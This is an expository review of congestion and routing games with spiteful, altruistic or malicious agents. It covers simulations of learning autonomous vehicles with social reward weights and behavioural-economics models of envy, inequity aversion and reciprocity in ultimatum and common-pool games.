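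In *Playing the Wrong Game*, Meir and Parkes (2016) expressed this dependence on the network as a general bound. They define a network's serial-parallel width $k$ as the largest number of roads that a single route can share with a minimal set of roads whose closure would cut the start off from the destination. The network of five linked roads has a width of 5. Series-parallel networks, which consist entirely of roads joined end to end or side by side, have a width of 1.

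Their theorem applies to a continuum of drivers of several types. At equilibrium, the cost to drivers of a given type is no higher than it would be if traffic were $k$ times as heavy and every driver were of that type. On a series-parallel network, selfish drivers are therefore never worse off among spiteful or malicious drivers than among the same number of selfish ones.

The bound holds whatever the other types want, provided that no vehicle drives in circles and the protected type's own cost does not fall as roads fill up. The second condition excludes drivers so spiteful that they prefer crowded roads. The bound also assumes that the traffic pattern is fixed. The malicious player who tossed a coin between two roads raised the selfish drivers' average cost from 1 to 1.25, although two parallel roads have a width of 1. This attack requires coordination, because a continuum of malicious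 drivers choosing independently would split evenly between the roads.

The theorem's bound can also be very loose when there is little malice, because it does not depend on the share of traffic that is malicious. On the five linked roads, the bound is a fivefold rise in delay, which happens only when almost all the traffic is malicious. When 1 per cent of the traffic is malicious, the delay rises by 4 per cent.

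Meir and Parkes derive a second bound that accounts for the number of drivers of each type. If costs are linear and everyone makes the same trip, the price of anarchy for a mixed population is at most a constant times $k$ times the average of the types' own worst-case ratios. Suppose a tenth of the drivers have a weight of $-0.9$ and the rest are selfish. The average ratio is then about 2.2, compared with 10.3 if everyone were that spiteful. The constant is too large for the bound to be a useful forecast, but the bound does mean that a small spiteful minority cannot do as much harm as an entire population of such drivers. Types with a weight of $-1$ or below have an infinite ratio, so the bound doesn't limit the damage when they are present.

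Chen and colleagues show a simpler bound for altruists on parallel roads. With a continuum of drivers whose average weight is $\bar r$, the price of anarchy is at most $1/\bar r$, even with nonlinear costs, as long as total cost is convex in load.

### Not knowing who is malicious

Drivers may know only that some other drivers could be hostile. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) studies finite games in which each agent is malicious with a known probability and otherwise selfish. Each agent plans one choice for each type, and selfish types minimise their expected cost.

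Even two agents choosing between two identical roads may have no pure equilibrium when one of them might be malicious. Suppose Ann is known to be selfish, while Bob is malicious with probability $p$ and selfish otherwise. A selfish Bob avoids Ann's road, and a malicious Bob joins her there. If $p$ is below one half, Bob is more likely to be on the other road, so Ann stays where she is and the plan is stable. If $p$ is above one half, Ann prefers to switch roads, but then Bob wants to switch too, whichever type he is, so no pure equilibrium exists.

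Gairing proved that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even if costs are linear, each agent uses a single resource and only one agent might be malicious. By contrast, linear costs guarantee a pure equilibrium in Babaioff and colleagues' model, which has a continuum of agents. Gairing also found games with a windfall, in which the possibility of malice lowers the social cost of the worst equilibrium.

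### Agents that want to beat their rivals

Blocq and Orda (2015), in *"Beat-your-rival" routing games*, studied agents that fall between pure malice and pure selfishness. Each agent cares about its own performance and its rivals' in its own proportion. In one version of the game, an agent's performance depends only on the worst link it uses, as when the slowest link limits a data transfer. This version always has an equilibrium, and its price of stability is 1, so some equilibrium is as good as the best possible outcome. But its price of anarchy is unbounded, so other equilibria can be arbitrarily worse.

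In Blocq and Orda's other version, agents divide their traffic among parallel links, and an agent's performance is the sum over all the links it uses. Blocq and Orda proved that, for one class of agents, the equilibrium is unique when there are two agents, and they gave an example with more agents in which it is not unique.

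## Experiments with vehicles that learn their routes

The theory mostly assumes that agents can work out their best choice. Autonomous vehicles would more likely have to find it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. Researchers have simulated this mainly with selfish or considerate vehicles. Only a few simulations include negative weights, and in the one that counted equilibria, no vehicle trained with a negative weight.

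### Ten learning vehicles and a yield sign

In October 2025, Psarou and colleagues simulated a small network with two routes between the same two points. Route 0 is shorter, but its traffic has to give way where the routes meet. Route 1 is slightly longer and has priority. At first, 22 human drivers learn from their daily trips for 200 days, and all settle on Route 0. Ten of them then switch to autonomous vehicles, which learn from scratch, while the other twelve keep their old habits.

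The network is designed so that if all 22 drivers take Route 0, none can save time by switching, and total travel time is as low as possible. A selfish vehicle therefore only has to learn to take the same route as the human driver it replaced.

This proved hard, probably because vehicles that try Route 1 delay traffic on Route 0. On one sampled day, two vehicles on Route 1, which has priority, delayed one on Route 0, even though one of the two had set off later. Route 0 can then look worse to a vehicle that is still learning.

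*Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026) summarises earlier trials of seven learning algorithms with selfish rewards on this kind of network. Some algorithms never found the best outcome, and others needed the equivalent of several years of daily commuting to find it. When departure times varied and the human drivers kept adapting, the vehicles failed to settle on the best outcome even after extensive training.

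The 2025 study added a social term to each vehicle's reward, calculated by rerunning each day without that vehicle. In one version, the term counts the vehicle's effect on the other autonomous vehicles, and in another, its effect on everyone. The study tested three algorithms. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) favours routes that have done well or that the vehicle has rarely tried. In independent deep Q-learning, each vehicle trains its own neural network to predict the reward of each route. MAPPO trains the vehicles together, but each chooses its route alone. The table gives average travel times in seconds over the last 100 days, first for autonomous vehicles and then for human drivers.

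| Algorithm | Selfish reward | Social term for autonomous vehicles only | Social term for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 / 65.1 | 57.9 / 51.7 | 57.9 / 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 / 64.4 | 57.8 / 51.9 | 57.7 / 51.1 |
| Deep Q-learning | 64.1 / 70.3 | 56.8 / 50.9 | 59.2 / 51.7 |

The social term saved the autonomous vehicles 4 to 8 seconds and the human drivers 12 to 19. Results were similar when the simulator added random variation to the traffic.

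Route 0 was already best for each vehicle, so the social term helped the vehicles learn what was in their own interest rather than correcting a selfish incentive. Part of the benefit may come from the scale of the rewards. These runs used a weight of 200, which widens the gap between the two routes' rewards and makes it easier to detect. With deep Q-learning, every weight tested except the smallest, 0.3, led the vehicles to Route 0 within about 400 days. Multiplying the selfish reward by a constant would have shown how much of the benefit comes from scale, but Psarou and colleagues do not report such a test.

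### Counting the equilibria

Ten vehicles choosing between two routes can make $2^{10}=1{,}024$ joint choices. For each one, Psarou and colleagues tested whether any vehicle could do better by switching while the others stayed put. At a weight of zero, the only equilibrium has every vehicle on Route 0. The same holds at 0.3 and at the larger positive weights they tested, up to 100. At negative weights there are several equilibria.

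This agrees with the junction model, in which spiteful agents take a longer priority road to block a side road. But nobody trained vehicles with a negative weight on this network, so the number of equilibria does not show which one they would reach or how long their trips would take. Selfish vehicles had trouble finding their only equilibrium, so spiteful vehicles, which have several, might not settle on any of them.

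The weight must also fall below some negative threshold before the extra equilibria can appear, as in the junction model. In each of the other 1,023 joint choices, at least one selfish vehicle would save time by switching, and a negative weight close enough to zero cannot outweigh that saving. The reward also counts at most one second of delay for each affected driver, so a vehicle that has a weight of $-0.3$ and counts only the nine other autonomous vehicles will accept a delay of at most 2.7 seconds to hold them up.

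The count also distinguishes between equilibria that differ only in which vehicles block Route 0. The vehicles set off at different times, so it may matter which ones block the route, but the number of equilibria alone does not show whether traffic differs between those equilibria.

The original equilibrium on this network already has the lowest possible total travel time, so any additional equilibrium can only match or increase it. On a network where selfish drivers make the total higher than necessary, another equilibrium could reduce it.

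Psarou and colleagues also give a proof that positive weights leave the equilibrium unchanged. Suppose that switching from Route 0 to Route 1 adds $\delta$ to a vehicle's own travel time and $D$ to the delay it causes others, after the cap. What the vehicle minimises then changes by

$$\delta+\beta D.$$

If $\delta$ and $D$ are both positive, Route 0 remains the better choice at every positive $\beta$. The proof assumes that $\delta$ and $D$ have the same sign, meaning that the slower route for the vehicle is also worse for the others. Congestion often breaks this assumption. In the earlier highway example for the price of anarchy, the road that is quicker for a driver is worse for everyone else, so a positive weight changes the equilibrium. Psarou writes in her summary that the social term preserves the equilibria, but the proof supports this only for networks like the one with the yield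 sign.

The formula also explains why negative weights matter on this network. If Route 1 adds 4 seconds to the vehicle's own trip and 8 to the delay it causes others, any $\beta$ below $-0.5$ makes Route 1 more attractive. Because the slower route here also delays others more, positive weights do not disturb the equilibrium, but negative ones can. On a network where the quicker road delays others more, a negative weight only strengthens the selfish choice.

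The printed formulas give the social term different signs, so it is unclear whether a negative $\beta$ means spite. The training results suggest that it does. If a positive $\beta$ had rewarded delay, vehicles with a weight of 200 would have had a strong reason to block Route 0, but they learned to use it instead. Psarou and colleagues left the equilibrium count and the proof out of the short version presented at a conference in May 2026.

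### Several equilibria without spite

Selfish vehicles can have several equilibria on almost the same network if a traffic light replaces the yield sign. In *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025) simulated ten autonomous vehicles and five human drivers with a light that adapts to demand. In each 50-second cycle, Route 1 normally has 19 seconds of green and Route 0 has 21. If at least two vehicles used Route 1 the day before, Route 1 gets 31 seconds and Route 0 gets 9.

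Everyone taking Route 0 is still an equilibrium, because one vehicle that switches alone doesn't trigger the longer green phase. But if vehicles 1, 5 and 6 switch together, their trips shorten from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57. Vehicle 0, which stays on Route 0, then takes 77 seconds instead of 27, and the average trip for the ten autonomous vehicles lengthens from 48.3 to 56.6 seconds.

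Vehicle 0 then gains by following the group to Route 1. After it switches, none of the ten can save time by switching alone, and their average travel time is 54.4 seconds. With the human drivers' routes fixed, the selfish vehicles therefore have at least two equilibria, with different loads and average travel times. As on the two identical roads at a weight of $-2$, a road becomes more attractive when more vehicles use it, but here the traffic light causes this. Psarou and colleagues found such groups in 244 combinations of signal settings and traffic mix, but found none with the yield sign.

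Several equilibria, or route choices that badly delay other drivers, therefore do not prove that a fleet's vehicles have a negative weight. Three vehicles that optimize only for their own travel time delay vehicle 0 by 50 seconds.

### Results on real road networks

On most real road networks, selfish routing does not minimise total travel time, so a social term can change the vehicles' incentives as well as help them learn. The 2025 study includes a short test on the Saint-Arnoult road network, where 111 travellers each chose among three routes. Ten of them switched to autonomous vehicles, which trained for 300 days with UCB and a social weight of 0.3.

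The gains were very small. When the social term counted everyone, the ten vehicles' combined travel time fell from 1,855 to 1,848 seconds. One vehicle with a long trip saved about seven seconds, and gains and losses among the other nine nearly cancelled out. The total for all travellers fell by 5 seconds out of 27,494, well within the selfish runs' standard deviation of 15.6 seconds. When the social term counted only the autonomous vehicles, the total for all travellers rose by a second.

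A larger follow-up in October 2026 gives clearer results. Psarou and colleagues simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, with four routes to choose from. After 300 days with only human drivers, some drivers switched to autonomous vehicles, which trained for 10,000 days while the remaining drivers kept their learned habits. The table shows the change in travel time in Ingolstadt from before any drivers switched to after 40 per cent had.

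| Social weight | Human drivers | Autonomous vehicles | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| 0.1 | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |
| 0.2 | about +1.0% | about −2.5% | about −0.4% |

The selfish vehicles shortened their own trips partly by lengthening those of human drivers, and a weight of 0.1 removed about a third of that harm. The improvement for human drivers, 0.6 percentage points, is about three times the standard deviation between repeated runs. Psarou and colleagues conclude that the autonomous vehicles also benefit from being considerate, but their gain was only 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A safer conclusion is that consideration at this level slows them little or not at all.

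At a weight of 0.2, overall traffic did slightly worse than with selfish vehicles, and at 0.5 the vehicles' own trips became even longer. The pattern was similar in Provins, where the losses appeared at a weight of 1. This is surprising because a higher weight brings each vehicle's objective closer to total travel time. In a congestion game that has a potential and only one equilibrium at each weight, raising the weight towards 1 never increases total travel time at equilibrium. So either the vehicles settled on routes that weren't an equilibrium, or the simulated traffic doesn't behave like such a game. The social term may also make learning harder, since it adds up effects on a thousand other vehicles while hundreds of them are still changing routes.

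Giving only some of the autonomous vehicles a social weight exposes a conflict of interest, because those vehicles can gain less than the selfish ones and their owners might well switch the weight off if they could. In one test in Ingolstadt, the researchers gave the social weight to the tenth of the autonomous vehicles whose routes most affected total travel time. Those vehicles were 0.2 per cent slower than when humans drove them, while the selfish ones were 4.2 per cent faster. The comparison is a little unfair, since the most influential vehicles may differ in other ways. When the researchers chose the tenth at random, the vehicles with the social weight became 3.5 per cent faster and the selfish ones 3.8 per cent. This gap is in the same direction, but it is small compared with the variation between runs.

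All the weights in the Ingolstadt and Provins experiments were zero or positive.

### When selfish drivers respond

The human drivers in Ingolstadt and Provins could not react to the autonomous vehicles. Drivers who can react may undo much of what a considerate minority does.

Wang and colleagues studied this at a weaving ramp, where through traffic can stay in the lane next to the ramps or move over. Too few selfish drivers stay, so altruistic autonomous vehicles do. But each one that stays makes the lane more crowded, which leads a human driver to move over, so the share of traffic in each lane and the total delay don't change.

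This continues until no human drivers are left in the lane. Altruistic vehicles therefore reduce the delay only when their share exceeds the share of drivers who would have stayed anyway. In one numerical example, the total delay stays flat until about 60 per cent of the through traffic in that lane is autonomous, falls until about 70 per cent and then stays at its minimum. In another, the delay starts to fall at a share of about 75 per cent instead of about 65 when the vehicles have different degrees of altruism. With several types, the delay falls in steps.

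Wang and colleagues specify four types of autonomous vehicle for their simulations, all with positive angles of social value orientation. Their theorem also allows mildly negative angles for human drivers, but they report no simulation with a stated negative angle. The theorem implies that a mildly spiteful driver moves over more readily than a selfish one, and that selfish drivers compensate by staying. In the example with the 60 per cent threshold, if everyone else is selfish, spiteful drivers have no effect on total delay until they make up about 40 per cent of the traffic that can choose.

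Compensation can also make a considerate choice harmful. On some networks, a few altruistic vehicles can slow traffic. Yi and Wei proved that fully altruistic vehicles never raise total travel time on a chain of parallel roads, and that they have no effect on any network whose routes all take equally long when empty. Both results assume travel-time curves of the standard form, with the same exponent on every road.

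In the example, a network of shared roads has a direct road beside it that nobody uses at first. A trip takes 13.89 units of time on the shared roads and 18.3 on the direct road, so an altruist who moves to the direct road loses 4.41 units. If nobody else changed route, this would save the others a total of 4.89 units, so the altruist moves. But the human drivers do change routes, and the saving shrinks to 4.38 units, slightly less than the altruist's loss. Total travel time rises until about 5 per cent of the vehicles are altruistic, although the increase is less than 0.1 per cent.

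The reward used in Ingolstadt also measures a vehicle's effect with everyone else's route fixed, so it could mislead vehicles in the same way. A vehicle with a positive weight is meant to help others, but on some networks it ends up harming them.

### Malicious and competitive fleets

Akman and colleagues trained vehicles with negative weights. They simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, with three routes for each trip. After 1,000 days, about a third of the drivers switched to autonomous vehicles, which used deep Q-learning. The human drivers' habits stayed fixed for the next 3,000 days, and then both groups adapted to each other for another 2,000. The researchers ran the simulation three times for each of six rewards, including a competitive one and a malicious one.

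The autonomous vehicles shortened their trips by up to 5 per cent. Whenever the reward penalised a vehicle's own travel time, the autonomous vehicles ended up faster than the human drivers, even when the reward was competitive. But this result provides little evidence about spite, because the competitive reward puts only a tiny weight on each human driver and is nearly selfish.

The malicious vehicles often took the longest route to obstruct the human drivers, but their reward is hard to learn from because it depends only on the human drivers' average travel time. If a vehicle delays ten drivers by five seconds each, the average over 800 drivers rises by only 0.06 seconds. Akman and colleagues limit the average to vehicles that set off at about the same time, which makes the effect larger, but other autonomous vehicles still affect the same average as they change routes. Rerunning the day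 without the vehicle would isolate its effect. The method that Psarou and colleagues developed to train considerate vehicles would therefore probably train spiteful ones more effectively too, if someone reversed the sign.

A fleet under central control avoids this problem. In *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers choosing between two routes. After 200 days, some of them joined a fleet whose operator knew all travel times and could predict how many human drivers would take each route. Each day the operator calculated the best split for its goal, so the fleet's vehicles did not learn by trial and error, while the human drivers kept learning from their own trips.

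When the fleet was small, malicious and disruptive operators behaved much like a selfish one. A small selfish fleet sent all its vehicles down the same route, which shortened their trips and lengthened those of the human drivers. The fleet's best route was apparently also the one where it did the most harm, so an observer could not infer the operator's motive from its choices.

The operators' motives were easier to tell apart when the fleet was large. With a large fleet, a selfish operator shortened travel times for both the human drivers and the fleet, and the human drivers gained more. Malicious and disruptive operators could make traffic swing between the routes and lengthen everyone's trips, including their own vehicles' trips.

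These swings served the operator's goal. Human drivers choose routes from past experience, so a fleet that keeps changing its routes can target whichever road they have come to prefer. Jamróz and colleagues point out that such a fleet does better by keeping traffic away from a stable state. Babaioff and colleagues give a similar example, in which a malicious player follows selfish drivers from road to road and no pure equilibrium exists. In both cases, hostility towards drivers who keep adapting prevents traffic from settling. On the yield-sign network, where the human drivers' routes were fixed, hostility instead produced several states in which traffic could settle.

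In another experiment, people could choose each day between driving themselves and joining the fleet. Malicious and disruptive strategies could then increase the fleet's market share. An operator whose only goal is to gain customers may therefore have a reason to give its vehicles a negative weight on everyone else's travel time.

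## Envy, spite and reciprocity in behavioural economics

Programmers chose the weights in the traffic simulations, but economists who study people have to infer them from choices, usually in laboratory games played for money. A single fixed $r$ fits these choices badly, because the same person may harm one opponent and help another, or resent people who are richer and be generous to people who are poorer. Allowing for this variation also changes the number of equilibria in shared-resource games.

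Because the games pay out money, the models use payoffs instead of costs, but $r$ means the same as before.

### A weight that depends on the opponent

In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands part of a sum of money. A responder then accepts what is left or refuses it, in which case neither player gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but real responders often refuse small ones. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, looked for weights that would explain the refusals. The data came from the last round of a ten-round experiment in four countries, with the sum scaled to 10 dollars.

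| Demand | Share of proposers | Share of responders who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 dollars | 28% | 100% |
| About 6 dollars | 52% | 82% |
| About 7 dollars or more | 20% | 65% |

A responder who refuses 3 dollars so that the proposer loses 7 must have a weight of $-\tfrac37$ or lower. In Levine's fit, the largest group of players sometimes accepts this offer and sometimes refuses it, so its weight would have to be exactly $-\tfrac37$. But proposers with that weight should demand 7 dollars, which is worth $0.65\,(7-\tfrac37\times3)=3.71$ to them, rather than 6, which is worth about $0.8\,(6-\tfrac37\times4)=3.43$. This group demanded 6. The refusals imply more spite than the demands do, and Levine found no fixed weights that fit both.

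Levine therefore let the weight depend on the opponent. Each player $i$ has a coefficient $a_i$ between $-1$ and 1, and puts on the payoff of player $j$ a weight of

$$r_{ij}=\frac{a_i+\lambda a_j}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the weight is fixed. At higher values, players treat an opponent better if they believe that opponent to be altruistic. Players cannot see each other's coefficients, but a large demand suggests a spiteful proposer, so even a mildly spiteful responder may refuse it.

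Levine settled on $\lambda=0.45$ and three types of player, which give the following weights.

| Player | Against a spiteful opponent | Against a normal one | Against an altruistic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful, $a=-0.9$ (20% of players) | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |
| Normal, $a=-0.22$ (52%) | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Altruistic, $a=0.29$ (28%) | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The ultimatum data constrain these values only loosely. They provide almost no information about how altruistic the altruists are, for instance, so Levine took that figure from another experiment, in which two players take turns either to grab most of a growing pot or to pass. He then tested the model on the other moves in that experiment, with no parameters left to adjust. The players' choices cost them about 1.5 cents per game compared with the best choices under Levine's model, and 14.5 cents compared with the best selfish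 choices. The model did less well in a game about contributing to a common fund, because most contributors gave part of what they had, whereas its linear objective implies giving everything or nothing.

Because the weight depends on beliefs, mistaken beliefs can lower players' earnings. Suppose two normal players share the common stock from the harvest game, where a user who takes $q_1$ earns $q_1(12-q_1-q_2)$. If they know each other's type, they take 4.32 each and earn 14.5, compared with 16 for two selfish users. If each wrongly thinks the other is spiteful, they take 4.67 each and earn 12.4, so the mistake lowers their earnings by 2.1, more than the 1.5 they lose through their own spite.

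Beliefs can also produce several equilibria. For the same parameters, Levine found one equilibrium of the ultimatum game in which every proposer demands 7 dollars and another in which every proposer demands 8. When all types make the same demand, responders cannot tell from it which proposers are spiteful, so normal and altruistic responders accept it.

### A weight that depends on who is ahead

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that many people dislike inequality itself. For two players with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, player $i$ maximises

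$$x_i-\alpha\max(x_j-x_i,\,0)-\beta\max(x_i-x_j,\,0).$$

The parameter $\alpha$ measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and $\beta$ measures the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $0 \leq \beta < 1$ and $\beta \leq \alpha$.

Collecting the terms in each player's payoff turns this into a weight that switches at equality:

$$r=-\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\ \text{when behind},\qquad r=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\ \text{when ahead}.$$

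With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, the same preferences make a person spiteful when behind (a weight of $-\tfrac13$ on the other person's payoff relative to their own) and altruistic when ahead (a weight of $\tfrac13$).

However large $\alpha$ is, this kind of envy puts a weight above $-1$ on the other's payoff. Paying a dollar to destroy a dollar leaves the gap unchanged, so someone who only wants to close the gap has no reason to do it. Fehr and Schmidt give the example of a person with $\alpha=4$, who would pay a dollar to reduce the other's payoff by 1.25 dollars, which corresponds to a weight of $-0.8$.

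With more players, Fehr and Schmidt average the comparisons over the $n-1$ others, so envy does not grow with the size of the group. A driver with a fixed weight of $-\tfrac13$ would accept a delay of 33 seconds to add one second to each of 100 other people's trips. An envious driver with $\alpha=0.5$ who is behind all 100 would accept a delay of only a third of a second.

On the two identical roads, where travel time equals load, a fixed weight of $-2$ produced three load patterns, but inequity aversion produces only the even split. In a continuum, the averaging removes a single driver's effect on the others. If everyone is on the first road, a driver who switches saves a full unit of time and ends up one unit ahead of everybody else. Being ahead lowers the driver's utility by $\beta$, which is less than 1, so the driver switches. The same reasoning rules out every other uneven split, however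 strong the envy.

### Equal harvests and the kink

The harvest game gives the opposite result. It has infinitely many equilibria with inequity aversion, but only one with a fixed weight of $r=-0.5$, in which each user takes $12/(3+r)=4.8$ and earns 11.52.

Suppose both users have $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$ and both take $q$. If one of them takes slightly more, that user's earnings change at the rate $12-3q$ and the other's fall at the rate $q$. The user is now ahead, where the weight is $\tfrac13$, so taking more is not worthwhile if

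$$12-3q\le\tfrac13\,q,\qquad\text{that is, } q\ge3.6.$$

If the user takes slightly less instead, the other's earnings rise at the rate $q$. The user is now behind, where the weight is $-\tfrac13$ and the other's gain counts as a loss. Taking less is not worthwhile if

$$12-3q\ge-\tfrac13\,q,\qquad\text{that is, } q\le4.5.$$

Every equal harvest from 3.6 to 4.5 is therefore an equilibrium. Each user's objective has a kink at equality, with a different slope on either side, and over this range neither user gains by harvesting more or less. In general, the lower end of the range is $12/(3+r)$ with $r$ set to the weight for being ahead, and the upper end is the same expression with $r$ set to the weight for being behind. No unequal harvest is an equilibrium, because the user who is ahead wants to take less and the one who is behind wants to take more.

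| Harvest per user | Earnings per user |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 17.28 |
| 4 (the selfish equilibrium) | 16 |
| 4.5 | 13.5 |

These equilibria differ in total payoff as well as in who does what. The best yields 28 per cent more than the worst and comes fairly close to the joint optimum of 18 each.

These equilibria also differ from the crowded outcomes on the two roads, where traffic returns to the same outcome after a small disturbance. Between 3.6 and 4.5, a user's best reply is to copy the other. If both have been taking 4 and one increases to 4.3, the other follows, and they stay at 4.3 until something else disturbs them. Two users with a fixed weight would return to their single equilibrium.

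A single selfish user removes the whole range of equilibria. Such a user is content with an equal harvest only at 4, so when paired with an inequity-averse user, both harvest 4. Fehr and Schmidt found similar effects in other games, including one in which a single selfish player can induce everyone else to contribute nothing to a common fund.

Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but leave them out of the model because such people have almost no effect on equilibria in the experiments they consider. They do affect the equilibria of the harvest game. With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=-0.5$, a user's weight is $-0.2$ when behind and $-\tfrac13$ when ahead. No equal harvest is then an equilibrium, because at any equal level a user would gain by taking slightly more or slightly less. There are two equilibria, which differ only in which user is ahead. In each, the user who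 is ahead takes 4.62 and earns 14.9, while the other takes 4.15 and earns 13.4. Both users would earn more if they were selfish.

### One formula for competition, equality and welfare

In 2002, Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, compared several motives within one formula. A player maximises

$$(1-w)\,\text{own}+w\,\text{other},$$

where $w$ equals $\rho$ when the player is ahead and $\sigma$ when the player is behind. If the other player has misbehaved, $w$ falls by a further amount $\theta$. Dividing by $1-w$ gives $r=w/(1-w)$.

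Different ranges of $\rho$ and $\sigma$ describe different motives. The next table gives illustrative values, and its last column shows what they imply for the harvest game when both users have them.

| Preferences | Condition | Example: $\rho$, $\sigma$ | $r$ when ahead, behind | Equal harvests in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | $\sigma\le\rho\le0$ | −0.25, −0.5 | −0.20, −0.33 | 4.29 to 4.50 |
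| Inequity-averse | $\sigma<0<\rho<1$ | 0.25, −0.5 | 0.33, −0.33 | 3.60 to 4.50 |
| Welfare-minded | $0<\sigma\le\rho\le1$ | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.67, 0.11 | 3.27 to 3.86 |

Competitive, inequity-averse and welfare-minded users all put less weight on the other user's payoff when they are behind than when they are ahead, so all three motives give a range of equilibria here. A range is therefore not evidence of spite. Its position is more informative, because competitive users always take more than the 4 that selfish users take, and welfare-minded users always take less. But a pair who each take 4.4 could be either competitive or inequity-averse.

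The term $\theta$ lowers the weight a user places on another's payoff when the user thinks the other has misbehaved. Suppose the welfare-minded users have $\theta=0.3$ and each thinks the other has misbehaved. Their weights fall to 0.11 when ahead and $-0.17$ when behind, and the equilibrium range rises to 3.86–4.24. The same two people could settle at 3.5 while they are on good terms and at 4.2 once they blame each other. If each regards a harvest above 4 as misbehaviour, harvesting at the higher level also sustains the blame.

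Charness and Rabin's experiments supported the welfare-minded version more than inequity aversion. Their subjects sacrificed more readily to increase everybody's payoffs, particularly the lowest ones, than to reduce differences between payoffs. They were less willing to sacrifice for people who would not make sacrifices themselves, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour.

### Measuring the weight as an angle

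Psychologists usually measure social value orientation, the angle whose tangent is $r$, with a short questionnaire. One common version, the SVO Slider Measure, asks a person to make six choices, each from a range of ways to allocate money to themselves and a stranger. The score is the angle whose tangent is the stranger's average amount minus 50, divided by the person's own average amount minus 50. A score below about $-12°$ counts as competitive, one between about $-12°$ and 22° as individualistic, one between about 22° and 57° as prosocial, and a higher score as altruistic.

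The score measures $r$ only roughly. One of the six choices runs from 85 for oneself and 15 for the other person to 100 for oneself and 50 for the other. Taking the 85 means giving up 15 to reduce the other person's payoff by 35, which requires a weight below $-\tfrac37$. This is the only choice that separates strong spite from weak spite. Somebody with a fixed weight between $-\tfrac37$ and 0 scores $-7.8°$ and counts as individualistic, while somebody with any fixed weight below $-\tfrac37$ scores $-16.3°$. People with $r=-0.5$ and $r=-50$ therefore get the same score, and its tangent, $-0.29$, equals neither weight.

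The angle from the slider measure is good enough for sorting people into groups, but using its tangent as the weight in a congestion model could easily put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold at which crowding becomes attractive. A single angle cannot show whether the weight changes at the point where payoffs are equal, although the slider measure has nine further questions that separate prosocial people who want equal payoffs from those who want the highest total.

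### People sharing a common stock

Economists have run many laboratory versions of the harvest game, usually with larger groups. Users generally take too much when they can neither talk to nor punish one another, and take less when they can do either. In *Appropriating the Commons*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002) propose one model of fairness to explain both findings. They argue that the pattern arises even if only some users have reciprocal preferences, meaning they repay kindness with kindness and harm with harm.

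Punishment can change the result of the harvest game. Without it, two users with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$ cannot sustain the joint optimum of 3 each, because either would take 4 and earn 20 while the other earned 15. Suppose each user can then destroy 4 of the other's earnings for every 1 they pay. The user who is behind spends 1.67 to destroy 6.67, which leaves both with 13.33. The punisher prefers this to keeping 15 and being 5 behind, which is worth only 12.5 after envy. Taking the extra unit therefore reduces a user's earnings from 18 to 13.33, so neither does it. Envy allowed harvests as high as 4.5, but here it motivates the punishment that sustains the joint optimum.

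Villages in the Italian Alps used a similar system from the 13th to the 19th century. Users of common pastures and forests could inspect one another at their own expense, and an inspector who caught someone overusing the commons received the fine. Casari and Plott (2003), in *Decentralized management of common property resources*, tested a simplified version in the laboratory and found that it considerably improved the use of the resource. A model in which each user gave a fixed weight to the others' payoffs, with weights differing between users, fitted the data better than one with identical, selfish users.

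An earlier account of these experiments, *Keeping an Eye on Your Neighbors* (2000), describes a puzzling reversal. Without inspections, users took more than in the selfish equilibrium. With inspections, they took less than the selfish equilibrium for the new rules. Spite can explain both. A spiteful user takes more in order to reduce the others' earnings, but also enjoys fining them. If an inspection costs $k$ and brings in an expected fine of $F$, a selfish user inspects only when $F>k$. A spiteful user also counts the other person's loss as a gain, and inspects when

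$$(1-r)F>k.$$

At $r=-0.5$, an inspection is worthwhile even if the expected fine covers only two thirds of its cost. *Keeping an Eye on Your Neighbors* reports that such unprofitable inspections help explain why users inspected one another so often. Whether spite damages a common stock therefore depends on what else users can do to one another. Spiteful people overuse an unregulated stock, but they may do the most to protect it when users can inspect one another.

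A more recent experiment tested fixed weights against inequity aversion directly. In *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026), 64 students in groups of eight divided tokens between a shared fund and a private one over 20 rounds. In some treatments everybody had the same number of tokens, either 10 or 25. In another, half of each group had 10 and half had 25. With a common weight $r$, each student's equilibrium investment in the shared fund is

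$$\frac{72}{9+7r},$$

which is 8 for selfish students and 4.5 at $r=1$, where the group as a whole earns most. For a group of two, the same model gives a denominator of $3+r$, as in the harvest game.

When everyone had the same endowment, average investment moved towards 8. If everyone had the coefficient of Levine's average player, about $-0.21$, the formula would give 9.6, so the result makes that much spite unlikely in the group as a whole.

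With unequal endowments, the better-off students invested more than 8 tokens in the shared fund and the worse-off students invested fewer. Inequity aversion predicts the reverse, because a student who dislikes being ahead should invest less and one who dislikes being behind should invest more. Each unused token earned 5 points privately, so at equal investments the 15 extra tokens put the better-off students 75 points ahead. That gap is large enough that the kink in the utility function at equal payoffs doesn't affect the prediction.

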